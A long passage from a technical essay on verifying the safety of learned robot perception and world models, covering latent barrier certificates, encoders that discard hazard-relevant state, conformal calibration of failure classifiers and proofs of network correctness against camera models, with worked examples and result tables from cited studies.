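An engineer might add a monitor that reads the latent z and the control input u during operation and raises an alarm when it detects a problem. The monitor's output at time t depends only on the values of z and u up to t. Those values are identical in the two runs, so the monitor raises the alarm in both or in neither. A larger network, a longer memory or training on labelled failures would not change this.

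The most natural kind of monitor checks the world model's predictions against what happens next. Cao and Bansal (2026) built one in *When World Models Lie* and found it valuable. In one test, a simulated car entered a slippery area that made it travel 1.5 times as fast as in training. A competing filter treated disagreement among several predictors as a warning sign, but the predictors kept agreeing until the car crashed. Cao and Bansal's filter instead measured the distance between the predicted latent and the latent encoded from the next image. This distance rose as soon as the car sped up, and the filter steered the car clear of the obstacle.

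The method detects a world model that predicts latents badly. In the two-variable system the predictions are perfect, so the distance stays at zero while the system fails. Cao and Bansal say their method gives no formal guarantee of safety.

The impossibility result fails if any of its three conditions is relaxed. If x₂ decays instead of growing, it stays bounded, and so does the harm it can do. If x₂ influences x₁, for example by adding cx₂ to x₁'s rate of change, an observer can recover x₂ as (ż − u)/c, where ż is the rate of change of z, although with c = 0.01 this multiplies any measurement noise by 100. If the harm from x₂ levels off, as it would if h contained ℓ·tanh(x₂) instead of ℓx₂, the subtracted term never exceeds ℓ, and the barrier 1 − z − ℓ is trustworthy even though x₂ is still hidden and growing.

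The construction therefore proves that a system can be unsafe even when its latent certificate is valid. It doesn't show how often real encoders discard a variable with all three properties.

### Two margins between the latent and the world

Mootz and colleagues prove that a latent barrier does limit how unsafe the system can become when the hidden variable is better behaved. The limit involves two margins.

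One is for model error. If φ changes by at most L per unit of latent distance, an error of γ can make φ fall faster than the barrier condition allows by at most Lγ:

rate of change of φ ≥ −αφ − Lγ.

The right-hand side is zero when φ = −Lγ/α. If φ starts at or above this level, it can't fall below it, so the margin is Lγ/α. Lutkus and colleagues had already proved this part.

The other margin is for the fiber. Engineers choose one reference state on each fiber and make sure that φ(z) is no higher than the true safety of that state. The fiber defect D(z) is the largest amount by which the true safety of any other reachable state on the fiber falls below that of the reference state. Then, for whatever state x the system is really in,

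1. h(x) ≥ h(reference state) − D(z), by the definition of the defect;
2. h(reference state) ≥ φ(z), by the choice of φ;
3. so h(x) ≥ φ(z) − D(z).

Since φ(z) never falls below −Lγ/α, true safety never falls below −(Lγ/α + D), where D is now the largest defect on any reachable fiber. This bound is negative, so the theorem limits how unsafe the system can become but does not yet prove that it stays safe. To get h ≥ 0, the engineers have to subtract both margins from the barrier and prove that the controller satisfies the barrier condition for the reduced function.

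Mootz and colleagues work through a case with a = 0.8, b = 1 and ℓ = 0.5. The controller does nothing, x₁ stays at 0.5, and x₂ starts between −0.5 and 0.8. The barrier 1 − z is 0.5. The latent model is exact, so the margin for model error is zero. The value of x₂ moves towards bx₁/a = 0.625, so it never exceeds 0.8. With x₂ = 0 as the reference, the fiber defect is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and true safety is at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. This bound is tight because a run that starts with x₂ = 0.8 has a true safety of 0.1 at the start.

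The same calculation for other values of a shows how much depends on the physics.

| a | Barrier reading | Highest level that x₂ reaches or approaches | Fiber defect | Guaranteed true safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 | −2.0 |
| 0 or less | 0.5 | No limit | Infinite | None |

Every row uses the same encoder, barrier, latent model and control input. The rows differ only in how fast heat leaves the vessel, and no one could infer that rate from the latent.

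Knowing the physics roughly may not be enough either. Mootz and colleagues also give a general formula for systems whose hidden variables decay at a known rate. It requires only bounds on the variables' starting size and on what drives them, and the largest rate at which h changes along a fiber. For a = 0.8, the formula gives a defect of at most 0.5 × 2 × (0.8 + 0.625) = 1.425, over three times the true figure, which lowers the guarantee from 0.1 to −0.925.

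### Which losses an encoder can afford

For linear systems, engineers can determine from the equations which discarded directions are harmless. Let the state x change at the rate Ax + Bu, with A and B fixed matrices, and let the latent be z = Cx. Consider two states whose latents are the same now and at every later time. The controller receives the same latents, so it applies the same u to both, and the difference d between the states changes at the rate Ad, which does not depend on u. If the difference does not fade by itself, the controller cannot reduce it.

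A system is detectable through its encoder if every such hidden difference fades. Safety needs somewhat less, because a hidden difference may grow as long as h doesn't depend on it. Mootz and colleagues call this condition safety-detectability. They prove that if the visible part of the state stays bounded and some further technical conditions hold, the fiber defect is finite when the system is safety-detectable, and no continuous trustworthy latent function exists when it isn't.

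In the two-variable system with a < 0, the hidden growing direction is (0, 1) and the gradient of h is (−1, −ℓ). Their dot product is −ℓ, which isn't zero, so the condition fails. If true safety were 1 − x₁, the dot product would be zero and the encoder could discard x₂ without affecting safety. Engineers can run this test before training a probe or a controller, since it uses only A, C and the gradient of h.

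Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, prove that training a world model to predict what happens next does not necessarily preserve the important directions. Standard training optimizes the encoder to make the next latent predictable, with a penalty that keeps the latents spread out. Without the penalty, the encoder could make prediction perfect by mapping everything to one point. For some linear systems, an encoder can minimize both terms while discarding every direction in which the system is unstable. It keeps only the stable coordinates, rescaled to have the required spread. These evolve independently of the unstable ones, so prediction is perfect.

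They tested the consequences on a simulated cartpole, a pole hinged to a cart that must move back and forth to keep the pole upright. A simple linear controller designed from the latents failed all ten trials with the standard encoder, but always succeeded when the encoder had also learned to support reconstructing the actions taken between two latents. Planners that searched over whole sequences of actions succeeded in at least 90 per cent of trials even with the standard encoder, so it can't have lost all information about the pole's motion. The experiment therefore shows a partial loss, while the theorem describes a possible worst case.

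### Sixty encoders for a cart on a track

Mootz and colleagues also use the cartpole, but they define safety by the cart's position, which must stay within 2 metres of the centre of the track. The safety function is h = 1 − |p|/2, where p is the cart's position in metres.

The first encoder was built by hand to keep the angle and speed of the pole and discard everything about the cart. The pole's motion doesn't depend on where the cart is, so this latent is fully predictable. Two runs started with the same pole angle, one with the cart at rest in the centre and the other with it at 1.5 metres and already moving outwards. Their latents were identical throughout. The cart that started in the centre left the track after 9.0 seconds, and the other left at the opposite end after 1.8 seconds.

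The main experiment used small learned encoders that compress the four state variables into two. The researchers trained 30 plain encoders to predict their own latents and to support a good controller. They trained 30 more from the same random starts, with the added requirement that a linear function of the latent recover the cart's position. Both kinds imitated the expert controller equally well. One plain encoder let the cart leave the track, and they excluded it from the count of useful bounds.

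A bound counted as useful if the barrier's highest value exceeded the sum of the two estimated margins, in which case the theorem could guarantee h ≥ 0 for at least some latents.

| | Plain encoders | Encoders trained to keep the cart's position |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the recovered position | 0.139 m | 0.006 m |
| Average model error | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Median estimated fiber margin | 0.803 | 0.032 |
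| Encoders with a useful bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

Model error, which earlier work measured, did not separate the better encoders from the worse ones. It was larger on average for the better encoders, and the two groups' ranges overlapped. Fiber margin separated the two groups completely.

The first row shows that a probe's average error over ordinary runs conceals a few pairs of distant cart positions that the encoder barely distinguishes. A typical error of 14 centimetres might look acceptable on a 4-metre track, but a fiber margin of 0.8 corresponds to 1.6 metres of cart position. In the worst cases, the plain encoders gave almost the same latent to a cart near the centre and one about 1.5 metres away.

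Mootz and colleagues acknowledge several limits to these results. They estimated both margins from samples, so even the 29 successes are not certificates. The encoders received the true physical state as four numbers, including the cart's position, whereas a camera-based encoder has to extract the state from an image. The number of successes also depends on α, a design choice. It was 29 of 30 at α = 4 but only 3 of 30 at α = 1. The plain encoders had no successes at any setting tested.

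The split also does not measure safe behaviour, since all 59 encoders in the comparison kept the cart on the track. For the one excluded encoder, the researchers calibrated the barrier on the four runs that stayed on the track. In the fifth run, the cart reached the edge, where true safety is zero, but the barrier's value was still 0.26.

### Hazards that the camera cannot show

Sometimes the image never showed the hazard, so the encoder isn't at fault. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, set up two such cases with a real robot arm.

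In one experiment, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. An ordinary colour camera can show that wax has melted but not how hot it is. The researchers trained one latent safety filter on colour images alone and another on colour and infrared images together, and ran each 20 times. The filter with infrared lifted the pan every time, while the colour-only filter failed to lift it in 85 per cent of trials.

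In the other, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might or might not contain rice. The colour camera could detect a spill after it happened, but not whether the bottle was full. Across 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only world model assigned a spill probability below 0.2 to more than half of the movements that then caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake once.

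Kim and colleagues then used linear probes to measure how much each kind of image reveals about safety. For the wax, a probe on the colour latents classified 87.0 per cent of images correctly, compared with 96.9 per cent for infrared. Most images were safe, so that gap understates the problem. When safe and unsafe images count equally, the colour probe's accuracy falls to 62.6 per cent, while the infrared probe's rises to 98.3 per cent. Their preferred measure is the share of uncertainty about the safety label that the latent removes, which was 0.22 for colour images and 0.80 for infrared.

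In a simulated version, a safety controller using such a probe must get a vehicle out of a hot zone before it overheats. The vehicle looks burnt in colour images only after it has left the zone, while infrared images show its temperature throughout. The controller accelerated out of the zone when given infrared images, but with colour images alone it kept the vehicle inside, where overheating never becomes visible. The simulator had supplied correct labels based on the true temperature, but the latent lacked the information to match them. In the imaginary diamond vault, by contrast, the labellers themselves were fooled.

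More information during training can partly make up for a poor sensor. Kim and colleagues trained another wax model that received only colour images but had to predict the infrared ones too. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. However, its latents still contained little information about the current temperature (0.15 on the same measure), and the temperature at which the filter lifted the pan varied more than it did for the filter with infrared. The training apparently improved the model's predictions of what lifting achieves, but not the filter's ability to detect when the wax was close to the limit. For the rice, the researchers instead made the filter more cautious by using a threshold set from labelled spills.

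### Lost by the camera or lost by the encoder

The two kinds of loss need different fixes. If two physical states produce the same image, every encoder gives them the same latent, and only another sensor or a history of earlier images can separate them. If the images differ but the encoder gives them the same latent, a better encoder can separate the states. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) makes this distinction and describes a direct test for loss in the encoder.

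The researchers simulated a ball rolling through a maze with one movable block and collected 600 pairs of scenes. The scenes in each pair differed only in the position of the block, so the same action was safe in one and caused a collision in the other. The block was plainly visible in the images. In the world model's latents, the typical distance between the two scenes of a pair was about a hundred-thousandth of the typical distance between unrelated scenes. A filter on those latents gave both scenes the same decision in all 600 pairs. A filter on a separate encoder, trained only to predict the safety labels from the same images, decided both scenes correctly in 86 per cent of pairs. When the safety labels were added to the world model's own training, a filter on its latents decided both correctly in only 10 per cent. The researchers also measure how cautious a filter on a latent space has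 to be by counting how often safe and unsafe cases fall close together in it.

The world model in this test came from Toso and colleagues and included their extra training on actions. Under their theorem, this training preserves the directions that actions can influence. Pushing the ball doesn't move the block, which may be why the encoder retained so little information about the block. Training that preserves the information a controller needs for balance can therefore still discard information about an obstacle.

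### What the probe's own properties leave open

Any probe gives the same answer everywhere on a fiber, so the semantic claim can hold only if the intended concept is also constant on every fiber, at least over the situations that matter. Whether it is depends on the world, the sensor and the encoder, so analyzing the probe alone cannot settle the semantic claim.

Knowledge of the encoder helps because it narrows down which situations share a latent. Developers can get some of this knowledge from matched pairs. For the pedestrian probe, they could photograph the same street with and without a person at the kerb and measure the distance between the latents. If it is close to zero, they need a different encoder, and further work on the probe would be wasted. Large distances in every pair they test are encouraging, but an untested pair could still share a latent.

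Knowledge of the physical system can make a remaining ambiguity tolerable. Suppose a parked van hides part of the pavement, so that the camera produces the same image whether or not someone is standing behind it, and no probe can be correct in both cases. If the camera had a clear view of that stretch one second ago and it was empty, and people on foot move at no more than 3 metres a second, then anyone there now is within 3 metres of its edge. The car can plan for a person anywhere in that strip. The 3-metre limit serves the same purpose as the rate at which heat leaves the vessel. It has to come from observing how people move, and it would not hold for a cyclist riding along the pavement at 8 metres a second.

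## A failure classifier calibrated on labelled outcomes

Knowing how fast people walk lets developers bound one particular ambiguity. Cases with known outcomes are a more general source of evidence, and developers can use them to set a probe's threshold. The resulting guarantee bounds a probability rather than proving something about every latent in a region, but it refers directly to the intended concept if the labels do.

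### A threshold from 99 unsafe cases

Suppose a probe gives a danger score to each action a robot plans. The robot carries out the action if the score is below a threshold, and otherwise does something safe, such as braking. The developers collect 99 actions that turned out to be unsafe and that they did not use in training, and compute the score of each. To accept at most 5 per cent of unsafe actions, they set the threshold at the fifth-lowest of the 99 scores.

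The proof ranks the score of a new unsafe action together with the other 99 scores. It assumes that the 100 actions are exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new action is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (ties aside). It scores below the threshold only if it is among the five lowest, which has probability 5/100.

Conformal calibration sets the threshold at the k-th lowest score among n unsafe cases, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down and δ is the target. Since k must be at least 1, a target of 5 per cent requires at least 19 unsafe cases, and a target of 0.1 per cent requires at least 999.

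The argument uses only ranks, so it requires no assumption about the encoder, the number of latent coordinates or the shape of the decision boundary. It doesn't need a mathematical definition of "unsafe" either, because the choice of the 99 cases determines what the word covers. It does require the new case to be exchangeable with those 99. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, provided the developers fix the encoder and the probe before looking at the 99 cases. If they adjust the probe until it does well on those cases, its scores on them are no longer comparable with its score on a new case.

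### What the 5 per cent averages over

The 5 per cent is an average over possible sets of 99 cases as well as over new actions. Once the developers have collected their 99 cases, the probe's miss rate is fixed and may be higher than 5 per cent. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains that this rate follows a beta distribution across calibration sets if the scores are continuous. With 99 cases, its standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points, and about one calibration set in twenty gives a miss rate above 9 per cent. With 999 cases, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points. Developers who want more confidence that their probe's miss rate is below 5 per cent can choose a stricter threshold. If they use the second-lowest of the 99 scores, the miss rate is below 5 per cent for about 96 per cent of calibration sets.

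The figure also averages over different kinds of unsafe case. If nine-tenths of the pedestrians a car meets are adults in daylight and the rest are children at dusk, a probe can detect every adult, miss half the children and still meet a 5 per cent target. Lindemann and colleagues note that a guarantee for each individual input is impossible without further assumptions. A common compromise is to calibrate separately for each group of cases, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) covers in detail. The developers then need to think of each group and have enough cases from it.

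Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that conformal guarantees hold even for a model that fits the data extremely poorly. For example, a probe that assigns random danger scores can still be calibrated to accept only 5 per cent of unsafe actions, but it will then accept only 5 per cent of safe ones too. The robot has fewer accidents only because it carries out fewer actions, and the proportion of those actions that are unsafe is the same as it would be without the probe.

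A milder version of this happened with the robot arm that tilted an opaque bottle of rice. Kim and colleagues calibrated two world models on 50 recorded spills with a target of 12 per cent, counting a spill when more than five grains fell out. The colour-only model had underestimated the risk in many of those spills, so its threshold had to be 0.02, while the model with a touch sensor could use 0.24. In 50 new trials with a full bottle, each controller spilled rice 14 per cent of the time, close to the target. With an empty bottle, which is safe to tilt, the controller with touch allowed the tilt in 60 per cent of trials and the colour-only controller in 18 per cent.

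### Zero errors in 3,000 cases

Once a probe's threshold is fixed, developers can test the probe on random labelled cases. If its true error rate is p, the probability of no errors in 3,000 independent cases is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which equals 0.05 when p is about 0.001. If the test finds no errors, developers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is at most about 0.1 per cent. Three errors would raise the bound to about 0.26 per cent.

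This applies to a particular probe, whereas the conformal bound averages over thresholds the developers might have set. Neither requires covering the latent space with labelled balls.

Random sampling is inefficient for rare hazards. If one street scene in a hundred contains a pedestrian, 3,000 random scenes contain about 30 pedestrians, and finding all of them only bounds the miss rate at 9.5 per cent. For a tighter bound, the developers need many more random scenes or a separate random sample of scenes with pedestrians.

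The cases used to set the threshold also can't be reused as if they were new. In *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) found this type of mistake, which they compare to overfitting, in a published theorem on how calibrated classifiers perform under attack. A later paper had repeated the mistake. Massena and colleagues use a second held-out set in their own version.

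### Reachable sets and a calibrated constraint checker

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) combines calibration with the kind of computation a verifier does. The system controls a robot from camera images, using a learned world model whose latents have 5 or 12 numbers. A probe called a constraint checker scores how safe each latent is. The planner searches for actions that reach a goal while keeping every latent the robot might pass through inside the region the checker accepts. It calculates those latents as a "tube" around the planned path, which widens to allow for prediction errors.

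| Step | How the researchers establish it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the prediction error in one step | Conformal calibration on recorded movements | New movements are exchangeable with the recorded ones |
| Tube of reachable latents | Computation | A linear approximation of the world model is good enough near the planned path |
| The checker accepts the whole tube | Computation | A linear approximation of the checker is good enough there |
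| Threshold of the checker | Conformal calibration on images that break the rule | The labels are right, and new violations are exchangeable with the labelled ones |

The method limits the total failure probability over ten steps to 10 per cent by allowing 1 per cent for each step. The paper's theorem then guarantees that the latents stay inside the tube with at least the chosen probability. The theorem does not establish whether the latents in the tube are physically safe, which depends entirely on the checker.

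The experiments covered three simulated tasks, with 35 starting and goal positions for each. A two-jointed arm had to keep one joint out of a range of angles, a gripper carrying a cube had to stay below 9 centimetres, and two arms had to move a rope over a bump without touching it. For the cube, the checker is a linear probe on 12 numbers. The table gives the share of trials in which the robot met the constraint.

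| Task | Tubes and calibrated checker | Same checker without tubes | Latent safety filter | No safety constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-jointed arm | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Cube | 94% | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| Rope | 100% | 69% | 37% | 54% |

The planners in the first two columns use the same checker and threshold, so the difference between their results shows what the computed tubes contribute. The tubes contribute a lot for the cube and the rope. A prediction error can easily push a path out of the accepted region if the path runs just inside it, and the tubes leave a margin for such errors.

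The absolute figures support a weaker conclusion. By the rule for zero errors, 35 safe trials out of 35 only show that the failure rate is probably below 8.2 per cent. The rope trials also went better than the theory required, since the researchers had allowed a 40 per cent failure level for prediction errors there. The only planner they tested on real arms was the one without safety constraints.

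Exchangeability is the least secure assumption, because a planner that has to avoid an obstacle will move differently from an expert who was free to ignore it. Nath and colleagues calibrated the prediction error on the same expert recordings they used for training. They argue that the movements in those recordings resemble the planner's, and they also keep the tubes within a region that contains 90 per cent of the calibration latents.

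The checker has a similar problem. Its threshold is calibrated on images of violations sampled from across the task, so it bounds how often the checker accepts violations sampled in the same way. But the planner's search favours violations that the checker misses. Even if the checker detects 95 per cent of sampled violations, it may miss much more than 5 per cent of those the planner finds.

### Overlap and the price of a poor latent

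In their maze study, Mootz and colleagues prove the conformal bound for a safety filter that uses any encoder with any classifier on top. The filter checks each action proposed for a ball, and the ball brakes if the filter rejects the action. An action is a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the movable block during the action or the braking that follows. The theorem also requires braking to work from every state in which the filter might use it.

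Since every encoder gets the same bound, the researchers compare encoders by how many safe actions each one forces a filter to refuse. They group similar latents and actions into cells and measure the overlap, which is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard. The table shows a small example with 100 safe actions and 20 hazards.

| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards | Decision if the filter may accept no hazard | Decision if it may accept 1 hazard in 20 |
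|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | Accept | Accept |
| B | 30 | 1 | Refuse | Accept |
| C | 20 | 9 | Refuse | Refuse |
| D | 0 | 10 | Refuse | Refuse |

Cells B and C contain both safe actions and hazards, so the overlap is (30 + 20)/100, or 50 per cent. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no hazard in the data must refuse B, C and D, and therefore at least 50 safe actions. If it refuses only those cells, it refuses exactly 50. The same reasoning works for any table, so the overlap is the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can refuse. Accepting cell B, and with it a single hazard, would reduce the number of safe actions refused from 50 to 20.

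The overlap depends on the size of the cells. It would be 100 per cent with a single cell and zero with a separate cell for every action. Mootz and colleagues used 100 groups of latents and 9 groups of actions, and the same encoder had the lowest overlap when they halved or doubled the number of latent groups. A trained classifier can make different decisions within a cell, so the overlap is not a strict limit for the filters they finally used.

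The comparison at a conformal target of 2 per cent used the same three designs as the test on pairs of scenes: a filter on the unchanged world model, one on a world model trained with the safety labels, and one on a separate encoder. Each design's threshold was the 11th-lowest of 598 hazard scores, with one hazard taken from each recorded episode.

| Design | Overlap | Hazards accepted | Hazards due to the block accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached by the planner |
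|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged world model | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| World model trained with labels | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate encoder | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

All three filters accept close to 2 per cent of hazards, as the theorem predicts. The column for the block shows that the filter on the unchanged world model, which barely represents the block, accepts hazards caused by the block at more than seven times the target rate. Its overall miss rate is still about the same as the separate encoder's because it detects nearly all the other hazards.

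Without any filter, the planner also reached 72 per cent of its goals, but 48 per cent of all episodes ended in a collision. The separate encoder's filter reduced that to 7 per cent. The other two filters reduced it further, to 4 and 1 per cent, largely because they stopped the ball short of the goal in more than 60 per cent of the episodes where the goal was reachable.

A collision rate of 7 per cent is consistent with a target of 2 per cent, because the target applies to each hazard and an episode can include up to 60 actions. If the planner proposes ten hazards in one episode, the chance that the filter accepts at least one could be as high as 20 per cent. The threshold was also set using random actions, and Mootz and colleagues leave extending the bound to planner-chosen actions for future work.

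### What the labels must be

The bound applies to cases labelled unsafe. In the maze study, a simulator recorded whether the ball touched anything. The researchers had trained all their encoders and classifiers on an earlier set of labels that omitted contacts during the pushes. They calibrated and tested with corrected labels, and the miss rates were still near 2 per cent. Errors in the training labels can make a probe worse, but calibration compensates by making the probe reject more actions.

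Errors in the calibration labels are more serious. Suppose the labellers mark 10 per cent of truly unsafe cases as safe because nothing in the video looks wrong. Those cases never enter the calibration set, and the probe may accept all of them. With a target of 5 per cent, the real miss rate could be 0.9 × 5 + 10 = 14.5 per cent. The human simulator in the diamond vault would pass calibration easily because it predicts what the labellers would conclude from the video.

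Labels therefore have to come from outcomes or from people who can judge the case. The rice grains on the table and a wax temperature measured by an infrared camera are both outcomes. For the rope, Nath and colleagues' labels rely on an estimate of how far it sags at each width. Where the estimate is wrong, the bound applies to the estimated sag instead of the actual sag.

Outcome labels are harder to collect when the outcomes are more harmful. Fifty spills of rice do little damage, but a target of 0.1 per cent for a pedestrian probe requires 999 scenes in which braking was necessary. Developers can stage such scenes with dummies or simulate them, but the guarantee then covers only staged or simulated pedestrians.

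### When conditions change

If the car moves to a city with different crossings, or winter arrives, new cases are not exchangeable with the old ones, so the bound no longer applies. The probe's output may not reveal this. The filter can also cause such a change. Cao and Bansal point out that once a safety filter intervenes, the robot makes recovery movements, which may be missing from the calibration set.

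In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a simulated car, but none of the images showed the car entering one of two forbidden areas. When the model had to predict what would happen if the car drove into that area, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. A failure classifier that takes such predictions as input would not detect the failure.

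They train several predictors and treat strong disagreement among them as a sign of an unfamiliar situation. They set the disagreement threshold by conformal calibration on whole recorded runs, because consecutive steps in a run depend on one another. This bounds how often the system flags a familiar situation as unfamiliar, but not how often it misses an unfamiliar one, because bounding that rate would require labelled examples of situations that have not yet occurred.

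### What a Lipschitz bound adds

A proof about the probe can preserve the guarantee when a change shifts the probe's inputs by a bounded amount. Suppose the developers calibrate the two-number pedestrian probe, using its score as the danger score, and get a threshold of 2. Later the camera becomes noisier, which moves each latent by up to 0.1. The probe's Lipschitz constant is 5, so the noise changes the score by at most 0.5. If the car now brakes whenever the score is at least 1.5, it misses a pedestrian only if the noise-free score would have been below 2. Calibration has already bounded the probability of that at 5 per cent. Without the Lipschitz bound, the developers would need a new set of labelled scenes from the noisy camera.

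Massena and colleagues apply this idea to the whole image classifier, from input pixels to output, by building it so that its constant is 1. Once calibrated, the classifier returns a set of labels that should contain the right one at least 90 per cent of the time, even after someone alters the image by up to a fixed amount. For ImageNet photographs and alterations of size 0.02, the sets contained 111 of the 1,000 possible labels on average. A competing method based on random noise returned all 1,000, which is always correct but uninformative.

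The proof converts a known limit on the noise into a correction to the threshold. A smaller Lipschitz constant, relative to the spread of the scores, means less unnecessary braking. The proof doesn't reduce the 5 per cent, which comes from the labelled scenes, or protect against a change larger than 0.1, such as the first snowfall. The constant-concept premise, which failed for the altered digits, holds here because camera noise doesn't change where people are in the street.

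## A network proved correct against a model of the camera

A limit on camera noise describes only a small part of how a street becomes an image. With an observation model, a full description of the images a camera can take, we can prove a stronger theorem, one about the state of the world itself. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (Yang and Rinard, 2019) gave the first such proof. Its network estimates a camera's position from an image of a road, and the theorem bounds the error in this estimate for every position in a stated range.

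### States, images and true answers

The specification begins with a state space S, which contains every state of the world that the proof should cover. For each state s, the observation model g gives the set g(s) of images that the camera could take, and a function λ gives the true answer, such as the camera's distance from the centreline. If f(x) is the network's output for image x, the claim to prove is

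|f(x) − λ(s)| ≤ e, for every s in S and every x in g(s).

This proof needs no hand-labelled images, because the state determines the true answer. If two states produce the same image, the network gives the same output for both. The claim covers both states, so e can't be smaller than half the difference between their true answers.

Yang and Rinard's algorithm, Tiler, finds a value for e in five steps:

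1. Divide the state space into small cells.
2. For each cell, find the lowest and highest true answers, l and u.
3. Find the lowest and highest value that each pixel can take while the state stays in the cell. These ranges form a box that contains every image the cell can produce.
4. Use a verifier to bound the network's output on that box, from l′ to u′.
5. Take the larger of u′ − l and u − l′ as the error bound for the cell.

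The largest bound over all the cells is the bound for the whole state space.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that in one cell the camera's offset d lies between 10 and 12, and that each image has two pixels. The camera equations give the pixels brightnesses p = d/20 and q = 1 − d/40. The network computes 30p + 20q − 19.5.

In this cell, p lies between 0.5 and 0.6, and q between 0.7 and 0.75. The network's output on the box therefore lies between 15 + 14 − 19.5 = 9.5 and 18 + 15 − 19.5 = 13.5. The error bound is the larger of 13.5 − 10 and 12 − 9.5, which is 3.5.

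Substituting the camera equations into the network gives d + 0.5, so the real error is always 0.5. Of the other 3 units in the bound, 2 come from the width of the cell, because the comparison can pair a true offset of 10 with the network's output for an offset of 12. The last unit comes from the box, which includes images such as (0.6, 0.75) that the camera can't take from any position. Cells 0.1 wide would lower the bound to 0.65.

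### The road scene

In the study, a camera hangs 20 units above a flat, straight road, where a unit is roughly 5 centimetres. Two numbers describe its state: its distance from the centreline (up to 40 units to either side) and its angle (up to 60° either way). The road, its painted lines and the sky have fixed brightnesses. Each pixel of the 32 × 32 image shows the point where a ray through that pixel meets the scene. As the camera moves within a cell, this point sweeps over a patch of road, and the darkest and brightest spots in the patch give the pixel's brightness range.

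The network has two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 units, and Yang and Rinard trained it on 130,000 generated images. They used 960,000 cells, each 0.1 units by 0.1°, and solved four optimisation problems per cell. This took about 15 hours on 40 CPUs. For comparison, they ran the network on images from a grid of positions within the cells and recorded the largest errors.

| | Proved bound on the error | Bound as a share of the range | Largest error found by sampling | Sampled error as a share of the range |
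|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | 12.66 units | 15.8% | 9.12 units | 11.4% |
| Angle | 7.13° | 5.9% | 4.08° | 3.4% |

The true worst error lies between the largest error found by sampling and the proved bound. The proof rules out a much larger error between the sampled positions, which sampling alone could not do. Its bounds are also fairly tight, and in most cells with a large bound the network does make large errors.

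An offset error of 12.66 units is about 63 centimetres, so the network is proved correct only within a fairly loose tolerance. On 99 per cent of the state space, however, the proved offset error is below 2.65 units, or 13 centimetres. Smaller cells gave tighter bounds. Total time was lowest with cells 0.2 wide. Narrower cells took longer because there were more problems to solve, and wider cells took longer because more of the network's ReLUs could switch on or off within each box.

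Engineers can use such a bound as a premise in a proof about a whole vehicle. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) proves that a car in a crosswind never leaves a straight road, however long it drives. The theorem assumes that the wind shifts by at most 1 per unit of time and that the position sensor is never off by more than 0.25 units. Sensor readings in the proof stay within 3.25 units of the centre, so the sensor has to be accurate to about 4 per cent of its range. Yang and Rinard's network is that accurate on 99 per cent of its state space, but the vehicle proof requires that accuracy everywhere the car might go.

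### Rain, glare and a strip of tar

The theorem applies to a real road only if the image that the real camera takes in state s belongs to g(s). In the road study, g(s) is a single image of a clean, dry, empty road. If rain blurs the lines, a low sun whitens part of the picture, or a parked van hides the road's edge, the camera's image is not in g(s) and the proof does not cover it.

A monitor can catch some of these cases. Yang and Rinard point out that it is easy to check whether an incoming image lies in any of the boxes. Strong glare would usually put an image outside all of them, and the car could then treat the estimate as unproved.

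Passing the check doesn't restore the guarantee, though. Suppose the centreline has worn away and road workers have sealed a crack parallel to it with a pale strip. The image might then fall in the box for an offset a metre from the true one. The network's output would agree with the camera model but be wrong by a metre, and no monitor that receives only the image could detect the error.

Engineers can add rain or glare to the model, but every addition either enlarges the boxes, which loosens the bounds, or adds another number to the state.

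Replacing an assumption about the network with one about the camera alone is still a gain. Engineers can test the camera model once, with a tape measure and some photographs, and then verify every retrained network against it without new labels. In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) compared images computed from camera geometry with real 640 × 480 images of a road sign and found that the corners were at most about 3 pixels apart. Their guarantee allows for a limited number of wrong pixels, but a large object in front of the sign or a change of light across the whole image exceeds that limit.

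### Position, pedestrians and deception

Position suits this method because the state is a few numbers, the true answer is one of those numbers, and geometry determines the image.

For "pedestrian ahead", the true answer would be easy to define inside a model, since a modelled street can include a list of the people in it. The difficulty is g, which would have to cover every image that a street with a person in it can produce, with any build, coat, umbrella or posture, and with any part of the body hidden.

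Even with a good model of people, there would be too many cells to check. Suppose that four more numbers describe one pedestrian (distance, sideways position, height and walking direction) and that each needs 100 steps. There would be 100 million times as many cells as the original 960,000, and checking them at the speed of the road study would take about 170,000 years instead of 15 hours.

"Deception" doesn't yet have a usable state space. A state would have to include what a speaker believes and intends, and g would have to cover everything a speaker in that state might write, but nobody has a theory that does either.

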